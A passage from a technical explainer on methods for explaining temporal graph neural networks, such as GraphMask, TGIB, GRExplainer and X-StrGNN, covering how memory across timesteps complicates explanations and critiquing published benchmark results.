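| The memory carried into timestep 3 | 0 | no |

An explainer that looks only at timestep 3 takes the earlier memory of 2 as given. It can drop the current message and still get "yes", so it returns an empty mask that reproduces the output. The mask correctly shows that the node needed no new message, but it omits the message from timestep 1, on which the answer depended entirely.

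Explaining every timestep separately doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the network's output layer ignores the memory at timesteps 1 and 2 and always outputs "no" there. The masks for those timesteps can drop all their messages without changing either output. The mask for timestep 3 can also drop all its messages and still pass its own fidelity test, as the other two do. But if we run the whole sequence with all three masks in place, the memory stays at 0 and the final output changes to "no". Running the sequence this way is a simple check on any set of masks made one timestep at a time.

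### Gates for the whole sequence

GraphMask could account for information carried over from earlier timesteps if we unrolled the network, treating the whole sequence as one deep network. Each edge would then have a gate for every layer at every timestep. In the example, the gates at timesteps 2 and 3 could close, but the gate at timestep 1 would have to stay open.

This is an inference from GraphMask's design, not an experimental result. Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not test a network that passes messages at successive timesteps. One of their role-labelling networks contains an LSTM, but that LSTM processes the words before message passing begins.

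The number of gates grows with the length of the sequence. The traffic network in the earlier example, which sends 3,600 messages in an hour of predictions, would need 86,400 gates for a day. The gate network can use the same weights at every timestep, so it doesn't have to grow, but training has to calculate gradients through the whole sequence. A reader also needs a way to summarise the gates, and averaging them over time would hide when the network used each edge.

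Edge gates also don't cover a node's memory, because it doesn't travel along an edge. Whatever the memory holds from the node's own inputs remains available even when every edge gate is closed. A separate gate on the memory can show whether the prediction depended on the past, as in the last row of the table, but not which earlier message mattered. A full explanation therefore needs both kinds of gate.

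Errors from baseline vectors could also accumulate over long sequences. If a baseline differs from a typical message by 0.1, it adds that error to the memory at every timestep. The total error approaches 0.2 if the memory keeps half of its value each time, and 1 if it keeps 90%. A baseline that works for a single prediction could therefore push a network with a long memory well outside its usual range.

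### What a gate cannot know in advance

GraphMask's gates receive nothing that the network computes after the message, which helps prevent hindsight bias. In a network with memory, this also means that a gate's value can't be based on whether the network uses the message later.

The 4 is necessary in the sequence 4, 0, 0 but superfluous in 4, 0, −3. The second sequence ends with a memory of −2, so the output is "no", and dropping the 4 changes the memory to −3 without changing the output. But the gate at timestep 1 gets the same inputs in both sequences, so it has to make the same decision.

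If both sequences are common, the gate has to stay open, and the mask will sometimes include a message that later events made irrelevant. If the message rarely matters, the gate may learn to close. Suppose that dropping the message lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.1 in one sequence out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.76 for that sequence but averages only 0.018 over all 100, below GraphMask's tolerance of 0.03. The gate could then drop the message every time, even in the sequence where it changes the answer, so the explanation could miss an early sign of a rare fault.

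Giving the gates access to later states would remove this problem but bring back the risk of hindsight bias. A possible compromise is to give them only the signals that control how much a recurrent network forgets. This would still need testing, because those signals can contain information about the answer.

### What changing the inputs cannot reveal

GraphMask acts on messages inside the network, while many other methods change only the inputs and observe the output. Vu and Thai (2022), in *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, asked whether such input-only methods miss important information. They concluded that changing nodes and edges does not reliably identify the parts of a graph that perform temporal aggregation (combining information from different timesteps).

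Two small networks illustrate the difficulty. In both, node $u$ receives the number 4 at timestep 1, and an edge connects $u$ to node $v$ throughout. In network A, $u$ sends the number immediately and $v$ stores it until timestep 3. In network B, $u$ stores the number and sends it at timestep 3. Both networks output the number that $u$ received at timestep 1 if the edge exists, and 0 if it doesn't. Changing $u$'s inputs or removing the edge therefore has the same effect on both networks, so no experiment on the inputs can show which node stores the number.

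The example assumes that an edge is present for the whole sequence or not at all, as on a fixed road map. If we could remove the edge at timestep 1 only, network A would output 0 and network B would still output 4. Gates on individual messages could also distinguish the two networks, because A needs the message from timestep 1 and B needs the one from timestep 3. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that a single mask for a whole sequence can show when information moved, but it does not rule out an unrolled GraphMask.

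### Explaining each snapshot with the memory held fixed

He, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, adapted PGM-Explainer, which fits a Bayesian network to the results of random perturbations, to T-GCN. They write the network's last step as

$$Y = \bar\Phi_{H}(G;\,X)$$

where $G$ is the graph, $X$ holds the node features at the last timestep, and $H$ is the hidden state that the network computed from the earlier ones. The explainer perturbs $X$ and keeps $H$ at its original value.

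This makes the problem much smaller, since the explainer doesn't have to perturb every timestep in the input. But, as in the memory example, a prediction that depends only on $H$ will appear not to depend on any neighbour. He and colleagues argue that $H$ can count as the configuration of the last computation. That definition is reasonable for explaining how the network used its newest data, but it leaves the contribution of earlier messages unexplained.

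They then look for patterns that persist. For a candidate Bayesian network $\mathcal B$ and a time window from $t_s$ to $t_e$, they calculate

$$F(\mathcal B) = \frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\big(\mathrm{BIC}(\mathcal B:\mathcal D_t) - \mathrm{BIC}(\mathcal B_0:\mathcal D_t)\big)$$

Here BIC is the score that PGM-Explainer uses to compare Bayesian networks, $\mathcal D_t$ is the perturbation data for one timestep, and $\mathcal B_0$ is a network without arrows. A candidate is interesting if $F$ exceeds a threshold. It is dominant if its window does not lie inside that of another interesting candidate. The search starts with the longest window and skips every shorter window inside one that qualifies.

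He and colleagues applied the method to taxi speeds on 156 roads in Shenzhen, recorded every 15 minutes. For one road, they found dominant patterns from hours 3 to 4, 6 to 8 and 19 to 23 of the day. Three neighbouring roads were influential in the early morning, and almost all roads within two edges were influential in the evening. He and colleagues suggest that the road is quieter in the early morning. The pattern is plausible, but these case studies don't compare it with a known answer. Averaging the scores over a window can also mislead, because a five-hour window may qualify when only two of its hours have very high scores.

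### Masking an edge over an interval

Hanano and Harada (2025), in *Method for Explaining Regression Prediction Results Using Machine Learning on Temporal Graph Data*, hide an edge's values for several timesteps in a row and measure how much this harms the predictions. They then compare the result with the sum of the effects of hiding each timestep separately.

The comparison can reveal redundancy over time, which tests of single timesteps miss, just as removing one edge at a time misses interchangeable edges. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if it received a warning at timestep 1 or timestep 2, and it received one at both. Hiding either timestep alone doesn't change the answer, so the separate effects add up to 0, but hiding both timesteps together does change it.

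In data on influenza infections in Chiba Prefecture, Japan, autoregressive edges, which carry a health centre's own earlier figures, were important when infections rose quickly. Edges between centres became more important as the epidemic subsided. Hanano and Harada measure predictive performance, so their scores show which data helped the network make accurate forecasts. These may not be the same data the network used, since a network can also rely on information that makes its forecasts worse.

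Testing every interval takes many runs, because a sequence of $T$ timesteps has $T(T+1)/2$ intervals. A year of weekly data has 1,378 intervals for each edge.

### Choosing from a list of past events

An event-based network typically predicts whether two nodes will interact at a given time, and the explanation is a small set of earlier events. *Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2023) introduced T-GNNExplainer, which finds this set in two stages. First, a component called the navigator is trained to learn how candidate events relate to the event being predicted. Then a tree search, guided by the navigator, tries different combinations of candidates.

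*TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) builds explanations from temporal motifs, which are small recurring patterns of events. According to Li and colleagues, it selects motifs, scores their importance and combines the important ones into a subgraph. Chen and Ying want the events in an explanation to be close together in time and adjacent in the graph, so that people can understand the explanation.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck*, instead train the predictor and the explainer together. Their method, TGIB, gives each past event $e_j$ a probability of being kept when predicting event $e_k$:

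$$p_j^k = \sigma\big(g(X_{e_k},\, Z_{e_j})\big)$$

$X$ describes the event being predicted, $Z$ describes the past event and how long ago it happened, and $g$ is a small neural network. During training, the method samples events according to these probabilities and applies the same penalty as GSAT.

The next table gives explanation scores from their tests. The scores measure how often a network makes its original prediction when given only the explanation, combined over explanations that keep up to 30% of the events. TGIB explains its own predictions, while the other methods explain TGAT's.

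| Method | Wikipedia edits | Student messages | US Senate | Canadian Parliament | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random events | 70.9 | 54.5 | 54.2 | 51.7 | 48.9 |
| Attention weights | 77.3 | 27.3 | 62.2 | 79.9 | 68.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 84.3 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| PGExplainer | 84.3 | 59.5 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 85.7 | 68.3 | 90.4 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| TGIB | 88.1 | 87.1 | 93.3 | 89.7 | 83.6 |

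T-GNNExplainer beat GNNExplainer by less than two points on three of the five datasets, although GNNExplainer was not designed for temporal graphs. One likely reason for the small margin is that TGAT attends to past events directly, so a static explainer already has access to them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about networks that store the past in a memory.

TGIB's lead is harder to interpret because the methods explain different networks. TGIB trains with randomly dropped events, so it should handle a partial history better than TGAT does. It was also about 230 times as fast as T-GNNExplainer on the Wikipedia data and about 150 times as fast on a larger Reddit dataset.

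A more basic problem is that TGIB's probabilities may not cover everything its prediction depends on. Its predictor receives the selected past events and $X$, which describes the event being predicted. $X$ includes the states of that event's two nodes, which the network computes from their past neighbours without applying the mask. According to the equations, an event with a low probability can therefore still influence the prediction through $X$. A strict test would remove the event from the history and recompute both inputs.

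### Should recent events count for more?

Several temporal explainers tend to select recent events. Seo and colleagues compared explanations for one prediction and found that the events TGIB chose were, on average, less than half as old as those chosen by GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. They consider this evidence that TGIB captures temporal dependence better, because they expect recent events to have more influence. *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* applies a similar idea by combining an event's influence through the graph with a decay over time.

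It may be sensible to assume that recent events matter more in the world, but that doesn't show that the network relies on them more. In the memory example, only the oldest message mattered. A network can also learn to rely on old events when it shouldn't, and an explainer that favours recent ones would tend to hide that error. Even when a network's memory does fade, the rate depends on the network, so it would be better to measure the decay than to assume it. With a factor of 0.5, only 0.1% of a message remains after ten timesteps, but with a factor of 0.99, 90% remains.

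### Generating an explanation node by node

GRExplainer works with both snapshots and events by turning each graph into a sequence of nodes. It orders the nodes by breadth-first search for snapshots and by time for events. A recurrent network then produces the explanation by going through the sequence and predicting which edges join each node to earlier ones. This recurrent network is part of the explainer, so its memory is separate from that of the network it explains.

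Li and colleagues report that GRExplainer improved fidelity by 35,440% when explaining TGN on a dataset of online-course activity. The percentage is so large because the best competing method scored only 0.005, while GRExplainer scored 1.777. A drop in probability can't exceed 1, so they probably measured the network's raw output, which has no fixed scale. Each score is the highest that method reached with no limit on the size of the explanation.

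Across explanation sizes, GRExplainer scored better than T-GNNExplainer and TempME in five of the six combinations of network and event dataset. However, its training stops when this score no longer improves, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't optimise for the score. The sign in the printed loss may also be a misprint. The loss subtracts the difference between the original prediction and the explanation's prediction, so minimising it would drive the two apart, which is the opposite of the aim Li and colleagues describe.

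The results for EvolveGCN bear more directly on memory. They compare GRExplainer with GNNExplainer, which was run on each snapshot separately before the results were merged. The highest fidelity was 0.620 for GRExplainer and 0.624 for GNNExplainer on one Bitcoin dataset, and 0.890 and 0.875 on another. By this measure, explaining the snapshots separately worked about as well. But the experiments used only four and six snapshots on these datasets, so they are a weak test of information carried over a long time.

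In another experiment, shuffling the order of the nodes in the event data had little effect on fidelity and sometimes improved it slightly. A good fidelity score here is therefore poor evidence that an explainer has captured the order of events.

### Separate gates for edges and snapshots

X-StrGNN, from *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, is the closest of these designs to an unrolled edge mask. It explains StrGNN, a network that detects suspicious new edges. StrGNN uses a graph network to turn the edge's neighbourhood in each of the last five snapshots into a vector $s_t$, then passes the five vectors through a recurrent network.

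X-StrGNN puts a gate $m_{ij}$ on each edge within a snapshot and another gate $g_t$ on each snapshot. The graph network's update becomes

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tanh\Big(D^{-1}W^{(\ell)}\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \textstyle\sum_{j} m_{ij}\,h_j^{(\ell-1)}\big)\Big)$$

and the recurrent network receives $g_t s_t$ instead of $s_t$. The matrix $D$ divides by the number of neighbours in the original graph, whatever the gates do. When every gate is 1, the calculation is therefore identical to the original one. In a test, the largest difference in any score was about 0.0000001, which is rounding error. PyTorch Geometric's GraphMask class fails this basic requirement.

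The recurrent network runs again after masking, so the final answer reflects the loss of an earlier snapshot. This accounts for memory carried between timesteps with only five gates for time, and it works because StrGNN processes the snapshots separately and combines them only in the recurrent network. T-GCN carries its hidden state forward at every timestep, so dropping an early message could alter every later state.

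One trained network produces both sets of gates. Its training loss requires the kept edges to preserve the prediction, and penalises the explainer if removing those edges, or the snapshot it ranks as most important, changes the prediction too little. The edge gates are computed from the graph network's final states, and the snapshot gates from the whole window. Both can therefore depend on later information, unlike GraphMask's gates, so amortisation gives less protection against hindsight bias.

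In the next table, temporal fidelity is the effect of removing the chosen snapshot divided by the effect of removing a random one. The characterization score combines the two edge fidelities, and stability is the agreement between edge rankings before and after a small change to the input. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Temporal fidelity | Characterization | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
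| Random | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.84 ± 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Separate optimisation | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| X-StrGNN without the removal penalties | 1.08 ± 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| X-StrGNN | 1.60 ± 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

Separate optimisation found the best edges but was slightly worse than chance at choosing snapshots, so an explainer can identify useful edges without identifying when they mattered. X-StrGNN was also little better than chance at choosing snapshots until its training included the removal penalties.

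Gradient × input, the simplest method, had the highest temporal fidelity and a better characterization score than X-StrGNN, and it takes only 1.79 milliseconds per explanation. Its lead in temporal fidelity is uncertain because there were only three random seeds and X-StrGNN had a spread of 0.36. Still, the results give little reason to prefer X-StrGNN, the trained explainer, except for its stability.

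That stability may partly come from the explainer applying the same general patterns to every prediction. After StrGNN's weights were replaced with random ones, the explainer's rankings still had a correlation of 0.27 with the original rankings. The paper attributes this to the explainer's own weights, which stay the same. The part that chooses snapshots also receives each snapshot's position in the window, so it could learn, for example, to favour the latest snapshot for every prediction. Comparing its choices with those of a rule that always chooses the latest snapshot would show how much it adapts to individual cases.

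All these results come from one detector and one dataset of student messages with artificial anomalies. Removing a snapshot means giving the recurrent network a vector of zeros, which may be an unusual input rather than a neutral one.

The study also found that StrGNN's published code rearranged the numbers incorrectly before passing them to the recurrent network, which would invalidate any explanation over time. For two features, $a$ and $b$, with values for three snapshots, the recurrent network should receive $(a_1,b_1)$, then $(a_2,b_2)$, then $(a_3,b_3)$. An error of this kind gives it $(a_1,a_2)$, $(a_3,b_1)$ and $(b_2,b_3)$ instead, so closing the gate for step 1 removes parts of snapshots 1 and 2. One can detect this before explaining a network by changing a single snapshot and checking that only the matching recurrent input changes.
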